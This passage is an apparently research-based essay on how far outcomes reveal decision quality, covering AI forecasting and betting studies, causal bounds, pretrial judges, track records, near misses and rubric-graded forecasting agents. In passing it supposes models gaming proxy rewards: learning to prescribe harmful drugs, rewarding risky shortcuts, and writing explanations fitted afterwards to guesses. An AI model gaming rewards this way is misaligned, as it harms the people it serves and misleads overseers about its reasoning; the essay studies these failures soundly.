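A similar mistake in medicine killed patients. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients whose irregular beats had responded to such drugs and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. In the part of the trial that tested encainide and flecainide, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the early measure, steadier heartbeats, but harmed patients in another way, so a model rewarded on that measure would have learned to prescribe them.

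### From forecasts to bets

Betting is the easiest place to check whether good forecasts lead to good decisions. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) used 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models to simulate several ways of betting. One of the researchers works at the research arm of Kalshi, a betting exchange. The table shows the returns for two of the most accurate models.

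| How forecasts became bets | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the gap between forecast and price | +38.9% | +29.0% |
| By the size of the gap relative to the odds | +14.6% | +12.2% |
| Only on the largest gaps | +8.6% | +2.2% |
| More on smaller gaps | −0.3% | −4.6% |
| Kelly criterion | −100% | −100% |

Within each column, the forecasts are the same and only the decisions differ. The Kelly criterion maximizes long-run growth if the forecasts are exactly right, but it can be ruinous if they aren't. The simulation left out the effect of bets on prices. Most of the 18 models lost money.

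Gu and colleagues prove that for bets in proportion to the gap,

expected profit = (forecaster's score − market's score) + (distance between forecast and price) − (cost of moving the price).

The middle term explains how an inaccurate forecaster can profit, so rewarding profit doesn't necessarily reward accuracy either. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, the price is 50 cents, and a forecaster says 90%. The forecaster is off by 30 points and the market by only 10, but the forecaster buys contracts for 50 cents that pay 60 cents on average. One version of GPT-5.5 scored worse than the market and still returned 16.8%.

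When there are more than two outcomes, the reverse can happen, and a forecaster with a better Brier score than the market can lose money betting against it. Suppose the market gives three outcomes chances of 10%, 89% and 1%, a forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. The forecaster has the better Brier score on average, mainly because it gave the second outcome 39% instead of 89%. But if it bets only on the outcome where it disagrees most with the market, it pays 10 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the first outcome happens, which is worth 5 cents on average.

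The team also let Gemini 3 bet real money on Kalshi for 26 days, and it turned $200 into about $361. Leaving out its three best and three worst trades cuts the return from 80% to 24%, so a few bets account for much of the gain. In a modest sample, *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) likewise kept the forecaster fixed and found that rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk improved the results.

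*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded search results for 150 open questions from September 2026 and later gave several models the same evidence. All of them were less accurate than the market. Where the gap was large, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of it as misreading the evidence did. Changing the search service altered a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. Choosing where to search is a decision, and rewarding the final probability trains that choice only indirectly.

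A planner may not need very good forecasts. *Plan Before You Trade* (2026) gave trading agents artificial forecasts made by mixing real future prices with error. Forecasts that explained only 5% of the variation in daily price changes improved returns relative to risk in all 15 comparisons in each market. But making these forecasts required knowing the future prices, so the experiment doesn't show that training a forecaster would produce the same gain.

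The 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their trained forecaster earned more than OpenAI's o1 in hypothetical bets on Polymarket questions, which shows that forecasting training can carry over to betting. But a good forecaster has little else to learn about betting, because the exchange lists the options, the contract fixes what each result pays, and a small bet doesn't affect the event. Anyone with the prices and outcomes can also calculate what every other bet would have earned.

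A company deciding whether to launch a product has none of these advantages, and the questions used to train forecasters are mostly about what will happen, not what would happen under each of two plans. A support business could test whether forecasting skill transfers to decisions by training one copy of its agent on forecasts, leaving another unchanged, randomly assigning customers to the two, and comparing profits, but none of these studies ran such a test.

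## When do outcomes leave decision quality undetermined?

Decision quality is how good a choice was given the information available at the time. An agent can make the best available offer and still lose the customer. Randomly assigning customers to two agents can show which agent earns more on average, but not whether either agent made the right offer to a particular customer.

### One renewal

Suppose a business has two offers for a certain kind of customer. One leads 70% of them to renew and the other 50%, but the business doesn't know which is which. An agent makes one of the offers to a customer, who renews. That result is only 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely after the better offer as after the worse one. If the business initially thought the agent was equally likely to have picked either offer, it should now put the chance that the agent picked the better one at 58%. If the customer had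 left, the figure would be 38%.

More customers would help. If the agent makes the same offer to 50 customers of this kind and 35 renew, that result is about 61 times as likely with the better offer as with the worse one. But this calculation assumes that the 50 customers are comparable, and a startup with one launch has only one result.

Even knowing how the alternatives would have turned out doesn't show whether a decision was good. A gambler who bets on a single number at roulette and wins can see that every other number would have lost, but it was still a bad bet.

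### Bounds without assumptions

In the renewals example, the agent made its offers at random. Of the 80 customers who got an offer, 56 renewed, and of the 20 who didn't, 10 renewed. Now suppose the same hundred records came from staff who used their own judgment and didn't write down their reasons.

If the staff had offered everyone the discount, the same 56 would still have renewed, plus anywhere from none to all of the other 20, so the renewal rate would be between 0.56 and 0.76. If they had offered it to nobody, the same 10 would still have renewed, plus anywhere from none to all of the other 80, so the rate would be between 0.10 and 0.90. The effect of the discount on the renewal rate is therefore between 0.56 − 0.90 = −0.34 and 0.76 − 0.10 = +0.66.

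The economist Charles Manski published this calculation in 1990. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general formula. If outcomes y lie between 0 and 1 and z is the action someone took, the average outcome of giving everyone action t satisfies

E[y | z = t] × P(z = t) ≤ E[y(t)] ≤ E[y | z = t] × P(z = t) + P(z ≠ t).

The width of this interval is the share of cases in which someone took an action other than t, because the outcome of t is counterfactual in those cases. More records of the same kind make the endpoints more precise but don't narrow the interval.

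With two actions, the two widths add up to 1, so the interval for the effect always has a width of 1. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) remarks that such intervals are often uninteresting in practice because they often include zero. When the outcome is yes or no, they always include zero. Perhaps the 24 customers who left after getting the offer would have stayed without it, and the 10 who renewed without it would have left if they had got it. The discount would then have harmed 34 customers and helped none. At the other extreme, all 66 customers who renewed with the offer or left without it did so because of what the staff offered them.

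To learn more, the business has to make assumptions. The review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding them one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the bounds. The table shows how much each of three assumptions narrows the bounds on its own.

| Assumption | Everyone offered | Nobody offered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.10 to 0.90 | −0.34 to +0.66 |
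| A discount never makes a customer leave | 0.66 to 0.76 | 0.10 to 0.66 | 0 to +0.66 |
| A second team had comparable customers | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.40 to 0.60 | −0.04 to +0.36 |
| The choice of whom to offer it to was as good as random | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

In the third row, a second team offered the discount to only 20 of its 100 customers, and 16 of them renewed. Of the other 80, 40 renewed, so this team's renewal rate with no discounts must be between 0.40 and 0.60. If the two teams' customers would respond alike, the true rate must lie within both teams' intervals. Intervals that don't overlap would show that the customers would not respond alike. Manski gives a similar example in which three clinicians' records limit a survival rate to 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. Together, the records narrow the range to 0.5 to 0.6.

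The last assumption identifies the effect exactly, but it's the hardest to believe about experienced staff. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that a conclusion becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger.

A business can make a reasonable decision without knowing the effect. One rule that Manski favors, minimax regret, is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best option. With no assumptions, offering the discount to everyone could lose up to 34 renewals per hundred customers, while offering it to nobody could lose up to 66. If renewals are all that matters, the rule favors the discount. The discount may still be the worse option, and the business could never tell from these records.

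### Did the discount make the difference?

Even if the agent randomizes its offers over enough customers for the business to know that the average effect is exactly 0.2, the business can't tell what share of the customers who renewed with the discount did so because of it. The two models compared earlier both fit renewal rates of 70% with the discount and 50% without, but that share is 29% in one and 50% in the other.

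Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the full range of possible answers. If p₁ is the renewal rate with the discount and p₀ the rate without it, the share of renewals for which the discount made the difference is

at least max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ and at most min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

Here that means between 0.2/0.7, or 29%, and 0.5/0.7, or 71%. Out of 100 customers, 70 would renew with the discount and 50 without it. At one extreme, all 50 are among the 70, so the discount wins over 20 customers and drives nobody away. At the other extreme, all 50 who would leave without the discount would renew with it. The discount then wins over 50 customers and drives away 30 others who would have paid full price. The average effect is the same in both cases, a net gain of 20 renewals per 100 customers.

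The uncertainty is even greater for customers who got the discount and left. If the agent had offered them nothing, anywhere from none to all of them might have renewed.

If a discount never makes anyone leave, the answer is exactly 29%. An experiment could refute that assumption by finding a group in which the discount lowers the renewal rate, but couldn't confirm it, because customers who react badly may be hidden in every group.

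Courts face the same question when they decide whether an exposure caused a person's disease. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required the exposure to at least double the risk. When nothing confounds the comparison, the probability that the exposure made the difference is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. A ratio above 2 therefore guarantees a probability above 50%, but a lower ratio doesn't show that causation is unlikely. In the renewals example, the ratio is 1.4, yet the probability could be as high as 71%.

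A log of decisions that people made on purpose can narrow the range. Suppose the business also has records of 100 comparable customers served by experienced staff. The staff offered the discount to 50 customers, 45 of whom renewed. Of the 50 who got no offer, 40 renewed. We know from the experiment that about 50 of the 100 would renew if nobody got a discount. Those 50 include the 40 who renewed without an offer, so only 10 of the customers who got the discount would have renewed without it. The discount therefore caused between 35 and 40 of the 45 renewals, which narrows the range to 78% to 89%.

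The staff's records alone would have been misleading, since they show renewal rates of 90% and 80%, only 10 points apart. The records are useful here because the staff gave discounts to people who would otherwise have left. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends such bounds to decisions with more than two options and more than two possible results.

### Judges and the defendants they detain

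In some decisions, choosing one of the options makes it impossible to observe the outcome. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since only some cases get a label recording how they turned out. If few of the defendants a judge releases miss court, the judge may be good at predicting who will appear or may detain nearly everyone.

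In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2021) examines when court records can show that a judge predicts badly. Decisions that look like bad predictions may instead reflect something the judge cares about and the critic has ignored, such as the defendant's age, or something the judge learned in the courtroom that isn't in the records. Rambachan therefore counts a judge's decisions as mistaken only if no combination of preferences and private information, within limits set by the researcher, could have made them the best choices for someone with accurate beliefs.

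He proves that without such limits, no one can detect a mistake from the records. If every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's preferences, the judge may accept a different level of risk for each kind of defendant. Any pattern of decisions then makes sense, provided that within each kind, the detained defendants could have been at least as risky as the released ones. Mistakes are also undetectable if the missing outcomes are unrestricted, because every detained defendant might have missed court if released, and so every detention might have been right.

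To make the decisions testable, a researcher must limit both. First, the researcher specifies which characteristics the judge may care about for their own sake. Among defendants who share those characteristics, the judge should apply a single threshold, releasing people below a certain risk and detaining those above it. Second, the researcher needs an upper limit on how many detained defendants would have missed court. The decisions are then consistent with accurate predictions only if

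highest rate of missed court in any released group ≤ lowest upper limit for any detained group.

Comparing judges can provide an upper limit on how many detained defendants would have missed court if released. Suppose a lenient judge sees 100 young defendants with short criminal records and releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. If the judge had released the other 10, at most 28 of the 100 would have missed court. A stricter judge sees 100 comparable defendants and releases 60, of whom 9 miss court. If this judge had released the other 40, at most 28 − 9 = 19 of them, or 47.5%, would have missed court.

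Suppose the stricter judge also releases some young defendants with long records, and 55% of them miss court. The average risk of released defendants can't be above the judge's threshold, so the threshold must be at least 55%. But it must also be under 48%, because the average risk of detained defendants can't be below it. No private information could make both true. However, the judge might treat long records more leniently for reasons other than risk, and only the researcher's first assumption rules that out.

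Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, report the results of this test for the 25 judges who heard the most cases in their data from late 2008 to late 2013. The court system assigned these judges' 243,118 cases nearly at random within each courtroom and shift. The researchers grouped defendants into ten levels of predicted risk and tried four assumptions about which recorded characteristics the judges cared about: none, race alone, race and age, or race and whether the charge was a felony.

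At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. They responded too little to differences in risk, and the mistakes were concentrated among defendants with very low or very high predicted risk.

Rambachan and Ludwig stress that the test examines judges' predictions and the assumptions about their preferences together. For example, a judge may learn in court that a defendant has a family and be reluctant to detain them for that reason. If such defendants also missed court more often, the judge could fail the test without predicting badly. A judge who passes may still predict badly, because passing shows only that some allowed combination of preferences and private information could explain the decisions. The data also predate New York's 2019 bail reform.

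Rambachan also estimated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed. Even under the least favorable assumptions about the missing outcomes, the algorithm did at least as well as the judges when it decided only the cases at the extremes of risk, and in some calculations it did up to 20% better. Letting it decide every case could make results up to 25% worse, depending on how society weighs avoiding detention against avoiding missed court dates. So even after the records show a mistake, choosing who should decide still requires a value judgment.

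Having several decision-makers doesn't always identify the missing outcomes. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show that their method identifies these outcomes exactly only under an assumption they consider overly strong. Roughly, getting a more lenient judge must not raise the chance of release more, or less, for defendants whose unrecorded characteristics make them riskier. This could easily fail if judges agree about the safest defendants and disagree about the rest. Without the assumption, the method gives only bounds.

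A researcher can sometimes still find a better rule without learning the missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) measure a rule's accuracy by how often it is wrong, and its fairness by whether two groups get the favorable decision equally often, which requires no outcome data. For some existing rules, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

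### The probability of a single event

These tests apply to large groups of defendants. To judge a single release, we would need to know how likely that defendant was to miss court, and it isn't clear that there is one correct number.

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Such a figure typically comes from a group of women with the same gene mutation, so the reference class problem arises again. Dawid asks whether the figure would settle on a stable value as doctors accounted for more and more facts about a patient. He sees little evidence that it would, and such evidence would be hard to collect because the group of matching patients eventually shrinks to one.

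We can't tell from outcomes whether the world is random. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) describes two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half the days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those days and impossible on the rest. Weather records from the two worlds would look the same.

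Dwork, Kim and colleagues therefore ask for something less than the true probability. In *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), they compare real outcomes with simulated ones, which they generate by flipping a coin for each person, weighted according to that person's forecast. The forecasts pass if, for every test A in a chosen collection,

|P(A accepts a real case) − P(A accepts a simulated case)| ≤ ε,

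where ε is a small tolerance. In the world where God chose the days, a forecast of 50% every day passes as long as none of the tests can pick out the rainy days. Someone who invents a better way to predict rain can add a test that the forecasts fail. Passing therefore depends on which tests people can run. Dwork and colleagues also show that auditors who can run a forecasting program on new cases can apply stricter tests than auditors who see only its past predictions, and they argue that courts' risk-assessment programs should be open to the stricter kind.

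Dawid describes a stronger requirement for people who forecast a long series of events from the same information. Their forecasts must match the actual frequencies overall and in every subset that someone could select using that information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. Any two forecasters who meet this requirement must eventually agree. But either could change any finite number of forecasts, including tomorrow's, and still meet it, so the requirement doesn't determine the right probability for any particular day. The forecasts that meet it also depend on the information used, so someone with better instruments could meet it with different forecasts.

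Roth and colleagues can guarantee, with a finite amount of data, that two models will agree about most people. Their procedure repeatedly finds a large group for which the models' average predictions differ and corrects the models on that group. They emphasize that the models may agree and still be wrong. If the models agree about 99% of people, Kasey, the man in their example, may be in the other 1%, and the researchers can then say nothing about his true probability. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or giving the person the benefit of the doubt, which is practical because they are few. According to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), later work extended the procedure so that the models also agree on the best action for each person.

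Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability is the output of some method of prediction, even the 1/6 for a die, which comes from treating the die as perfectly symmetrical. On this view, probabilities are useful when they are calibrated over a set of events, meaning that

sum of the probabilities = number of events that happen.

Höltgen proves that if this holds separately for every group of events with equal stakes, the expected values add up to the total that the decision-maker actually receives. Without the equal-stakes condition, the two totals can differ. Suppose a business estimates a 60% chance of renewal for each of twenty customers, ten worth £100 and ten worth £1,000. If eight of the small customers and four of the large ones renew, the business gets the 12 renewals it predicted but earns £4,800 instead of the expected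 £6,600.

A single event either happens or doesn't, so its observed frequency can equal the forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. A 60% forecast for a single product launch can be right only as part of a larger set of events, which someone has to choose.

Dawid quotes President Obama's description of the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden as "a 55/45 situation", since nobody could be sure that bin Laden was there. Suppose the raid was worth the risk only if the chance he was there was at least 50%, and an adviser had put that chance at 40%. The raid was then a good decision by Obama's figure but a bad one by the adviser's. Finding bin Laden there was only 55/40, or about 1.4, times as likely under Obama's figure as under the adviser's, so the raid's success is about as informative as one renewal.

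### Luck and skill in track records

A long track record gives more information, but often less than people expect. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always 10 percentage points off. For example, every event might have a 50% chance, while the second forecaster always says 60%.

The perfect forecaster's Brier reward is higher by an average of 0.01 per event, but the standard deviation of this lead is 0.1. After n independent events, the standard deviation of the average lead is 0.1/√n.

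| Events | Standard deviation of average lead | Chance that the worse forecaster is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 16% |
| 400 | 0.005 | 2% |

Picking the winner from a large field makes luck more important. If ten forecasters are each 10 points off and their errors are independent, there is about an 80% chance that at least one beats a perfect forecaster over 100 events.

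In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities, so we can only compare forecasters with one another. MacKay calculates that if two people's forecasts typically differ by 10 points, their average scores over 100 questions must differ by more than about 0.02 before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. In 2010, MacKay won a World Cup forecasting contest at the University of York's mathematics department by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes that the win was probably luck. The runner-up had copied the bookmakers' odds.

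In these contests, everyone forecasts the same matches. Managers, surgeons and judges usually handle different cases, so their track records also reflect how hard those cases were. A surgeon who accepts the sickest patients may lose more patients than a less skilled colleague.

### Three hundred clean decisions

Track records are least informative about rare disasters. Suppose an agent has made 300 decisions and none has led to a disaster. If each decision carried a 1% risk, the chance of seeing no disasters would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only rates above about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this limit is 3 divided by the number of decisions, provided none led to a disaster. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 decisions without a disaster.

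| True rate of disaster | Chance of 300 clean decisions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 200 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% |

Suppose each decision earns £500 and a disaster costs £100,000. The agent breaks even if 1 decision in 200 ends in disaster. After 300 decisions without a disaster, it has earned £150,000, and every decision looks like a success. But if the true disaster rate is 1 in 100, the agent loses an average of £500 per decision. Training on these results would reward whatever the agent was doing, including any shortcuts that created the risk.

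Asking for forecasts doesn't solve the problem. For rare events such as earthquakes, MacKay suggests a proper scoring rule that gives a forecast of q a score of 1 − q, plus ln q if the event happens. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 1,000, and one forecaster gives that figure while another says 1 in 10,000. Each time nothing happens, the second forecaster gains 0.0009 on the first. A single disaster would lower the second forecaster's score by about 2.3 relative to the first's, far more than the 0.27 gained over 300 cases without one. But there is a 74% chance that no disaster happens in 300 cases, and then the forecaster who understated the risk tenfold has the better score.

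These calculations also assume that the decisions are independent and that the risk stays the same. A bank that granted 300 mortgages during a housing boom may have had no defaults, but a fall in house prices could cause many at once. The 300 loans without defaults provide almost no evidence of how the loans would do in a crash, and another 3,000 from the same boom would add almost none.

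## What can one event teach besides whether it went well?

A startup that launches its only product gets one result. A reward records that result as a single number and leaves out the startup's other evidence, such as the founders' emails about the price, the forecasts they made beforehand, complaints from early customers and a log of the night the servers nearly failed.

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies organizations use to learn from events that rarely happen. An organization can experience an event more richly by recording more about it and interpreting it in several ways. It can also simulate experience by studying what almost happened or could have happened.

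### More detail, still one case

The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1 rev2* (2022) recommends treating a unique event as a detailed story instead of a single data point, and collecting interpretations from people with different expertise and backgrounds. *Dynamics of an orthopaedic team* describes one way to do this, called a learning history. Researchers interview the people involved, then combine those accounts with their own interpretation in one document.

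Suppose an agent offers a customer a discount and she leaves anyway. The business learns little about the offer from that result alone. But its records show that she had asked twice for a feature the product already has, and that her last invoice charged her double. The business can fix both problems without knowing whether either one made her leave.

These details don't count as extra cases, because they all come from one customer. The more details there are, the easier it is to find some that fit any explanation. March and colleagues warn that the methods they observed guarantee neither agreement about what happened nor valid knowledge, so an organization can settle on a shared story that is false. Written records help only if people read them. *"Attending to History" in Major System Change in Healthcare in England* examined a reorganization of cancer surgery in Greater Manchester. It found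 many personal accounts of earlier attempts, but no evidence that interviewees had read the regulator's 2013 reports.

### Near misses

Near misses can provide more cases to study when accidents are rare. According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the nuclear and aviation industries investigate accidents closely but have few to learn from, which makes near accidents a useful source of warning signs. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes research in which pilots fairly often misread instruments or operated the wrong control. These errors didn't always lead to accidents, partly because pilots often noticed them in time, but researchers could still link them to the design of the displays and controls. Engineers can change that design before a crash happens.

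Suppose that ten of the agent's 300 decisions without a disaster were close calls. Its disaster rate is roughly

dangerous situations per decision × chance that a dangerous situation ends in disaster.

We can estimate from the record that dangerous situations occur in about 1 in 30 decisions, but we can tell much less about how often they end in disaster. In the earlier example, the agent broke even at one disaster per 200 decisions, so its decisions are profitable only if fewer than 15% of dangerous situations end in disaster. If the true rate were exactly 15%, there would still be a 20% chance that all ten in the record ended safely.

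People can take a close call as proof of danger or as proof that the safeguards work. The O-rings, the seals in the space shuttles' booster rockets, had failed nine times before Challenger exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) quotes the official commission's finding that neither NASA nor the company that designed the seals responded adequately to internal warnings. If each failure had a 10% chance of destroying a shuttle, the chance of getting through nine of them safely was 39%.

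Calling something a near miss requires a judgment about what might have happened. In the experiments in Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum's *Understanding "almost"*, people judged that something had almost happened when a small change to its cause would have made it happen. So two engineers who disagree about how a seal fails may also disagree about whether it nearly failed.

Imagined histories rely even more on such beliefs. The startup's founders could write out how their launch would have gone if a rival had launched a week earlier, and might discover a risk they hadn't prepared for. But like a simulator, the exercise produces no new observations of the real world.

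### Grading a forecaster's reasoning

A decision also leaves a record of the reasoning behind it, which someone can grade before the outcome is known. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) used such grades to train forecasting agents. They checked 150 attempts by advanced agents to forecast 30 Polymarket questions, looking for errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. The agents predicted the right outcome about as often in attempts with errors as in those without. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes can't reveal flawed reasoning, but it's also possible that these errors had little effect on accuracy.

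Their agent searches the web and, after finishing a line of inquiry, writes a summary of its evidence, current probabilities and remaining questions. It then discards the raw search results and continues from the summary. Each summary ends a segment of work. A language model that doesn't know the outcome grades the segment on its searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and summary. Each of these five areas has three criteria worth up to 2 points, so

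reward = points / 30, or −1 for a serious violation such as an invented fact.

Chai and colleagues first trained a 35-billion-parameter model to imitate examples of this process from 1,646 questions, then used the rubric to train it on 680 questions. They tried both GRPO and PPO, an older method that uses a learned value function as its baseline. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) on later questions.

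| | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After rubric training with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| After rubric training with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

For the PPO model, most of the improvement on ForecastBench came from rubric training, but about four fifths of the improvement on Polymarket came before that training. The rubric also didn't work reliably without the summaries. When agents worked without summaries and received one grade for the whole attempt, PPO worsened the original model's Polymarket score from 0.221 to about 0.238, while GRPO improved it to about 0.162.

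Some of the accuracy may have come from traders. One agent raised its forecast from 4% to 94% partly because it had found a high market price in its search, and the rubric gives credit for basing a probability on such a price.

The 355 test questions measure the accuracy of the trained forecasters. They don't directly test whether segments with higher grades lead to better forecasts. This matters because the paper's mathematical case for rubrics assumes an ideal grade,

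grade = expected final reward after the segment − expected final reward before it.

Chai and colleagues prove that such grades would move training in the same direction on average as outcome rewards, with less noise from later events, and show that this advantage remains if the grading errors are small enough. But the actual rubric gives points for good practice, and only a comparison with outcomes could show how closely those points match gains in expected accuracy.

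### Explanations checked against outcomes

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a rubric for scoring explanations with outcomes. The researchers used 55,463 explanations that people had written for their forecasts in a tournament from 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o scored each one for 60 features, such as statistical reasoning, extreme confidence and whether the explanation matched the forecast. The researchers then used the outcomes to weight the features, and tested the combined score on explanations they hadn't used to set the weights.

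The score's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters' averages over a season. If scores and accuracy were normally distributed, a forecast whose explanation scored one standard deviation higher than another's would be the more accurate one about 55% of the time. For forecasters, the figure would be higher, about 66%, because averaging over many forecasts removes much of the luck.

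The explanation score was more useful for identifying bad forecasts than for picking the best ones. When forecasts were divided into nine groups by score, accuracy rose sharply across the bottom three groups and only slightly across the rest. A forecaster's past accuracy was a better guide than the score, but a decision-maker can use the score when there is no track record.

The 55,463 explanations concern only 368 events, so, as with AlphaBet's repeated forecasts, there are far fewer independent outcomes than explanations. GPT-4o's training data might also have included the outcomes of these events, so the researchers applied the same weights to forecasts of events in 2025, after that data ended. The correlation for single forecasts was 0.16, across 42,809 explanations but only 24 questions.

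Human judges had rated 5,190 of the tournament explanations for usefulness. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the feature score on the same explanations. The judges strongly favored longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because GPT-4o saw each forecast's probability and the human judges didn't. On the 2025 questions, human ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy for single forecasts, slightly better than the feature score.

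These correlations don't show that training on the features would improve forecasts. A model rewarded for explanations that match its forecasts could keep guessing and learn to write a suitable explanation afterwards.

### Learning from a customer's reply

In a support chat like the one Feng described, the customer's next message can contain more information than a satisfaction score. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such messages to train agents. A judge model reads the user's reply and scores the agent's previous answer +1, 0 or −1. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also rewrites that correction as a short hint.

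The system adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how this changes the probabilities of the tokens the model might have written. Training then moves the model toward those new probabilities even when it doesn't have the hint. This is called self-distillation, because the model with the hint teaches the same model without it. For each likely token, the advantage is

weight × ln(probability with the hint / probability without it),

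where the weight is larger for tokens the model was already likely to write. Suppose a user complains about bold text, and the hint lowers the probability of a bold marker from 40% to 5%. The logarithm is −2.1, which Wang and colleagues would limit to −1 in their tests with simulated users, to keep training stable.

None of this requires returning to the customer, because the system only recalculates the probabilities of an answer the agent has already given. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still needs replay, because it has the model retry the task.

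Wang and colleagues tested their method with language models playing three users. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted grading reports of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. When all three shared one model, it learned their preferences in an average of 10.3 sessions using both scores and hints, 14.1 using scores alone and 29.7 using hints alone. Two tools that don't retrain the model but give it a memory took 14.5 and 14.9 sessions. When each user had a separate model, the full method was barely faster, taking 15.0 sessions compared with 15.1 for both memory tools.

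All three preferences are about style. A grading report can be 100 tokens long and still give a student the wrong mark, so the tests don't show that the method teaches good decisions.

Signals from individual steps can also help in long tasks. On math problems where the model could use tools, adding a judge's score for each step to the final reward raised accuracy from 0.19 to 0.25.

A written reply can even provide evidence about the option not taken. A customer who leaves might write that she would have stayed for a £10 discount, which a reward of zero can't convey. But she may be wrong about what she would have done, and customers who learn that such messages lead to discounts will have a reason to send them.

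### Hiding the result from the judge

People who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by the result. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anesthesiologists to review cases in which patients had been injured. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Reviewers were about 30 percentage points less likely to call the care appropriate when the injury was permanent.

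A business can reduce this bias by having decision-makers record their options, forecasts and reasons before the result is known, then giving reviewers that record without the result. It also needs to include decisions that went well, because reviewers who are given only failures will guess that things went badly.

A record of how a forecast was made can expose a mistake whatever the outcome. One of Chai and colleagues' agents had to estimate the chance that Airbnb's shares would reach $188 in a particular week. It found a reported high of $189.33 and answered 98%. It then read that only prices after the betting market opened would count, and eventually lowered its forecast to 45%. The answer turned out to be no, but even without knowing that, a reviewer could see that the 98% forecast relied on a price that might not count.

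Judges can evaluate reasoning poorly even when they don't know the result. The tournament judges rated explanations while they were still forecasting the same questions, so they didn't know the answers. Their ratings were only weakly related to accuracy, and pairs of judges often disagreed.

### Does the judge add information?

Judges may lack the skill to recognize a good plan. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had language models choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the best model was about two standard errors above chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November 2026, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Even a model that always agreed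 with the experts could be wrong about which project would succeed.

A skeptic could argue that these judgments add only the judge's prior beliefs. If a rubric rewards the use of past frequencies, training will produce a model that uses them whether or not they help. Grading more decisions with the same rubric can't correct this, because the grades don't depend on how the decisions turn out.

A judge who reads the record can learn facts that the outcome doesn't reveal, such as that the agent invented a figure or never considered a smaller discount. Past outcomes can also supply the standard for judging those facts. Karvetski and colleagues used 368 past events to estimate how much extreme confidence should count against a forecast. Applying that estimate to a new forecast pools the new case with the old ones, which works only if they are similar.

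The case for judges is therefore strongest when they look for errors that someone can verify, or use a rubric that has predicted outcomes in similar cases. For example, a reviewer can establish that a startup's founders misread a supplier's contract before launch. But the reviewer would need evidence from other launches to support the opinion that the founders should have waited six months to improve the product.
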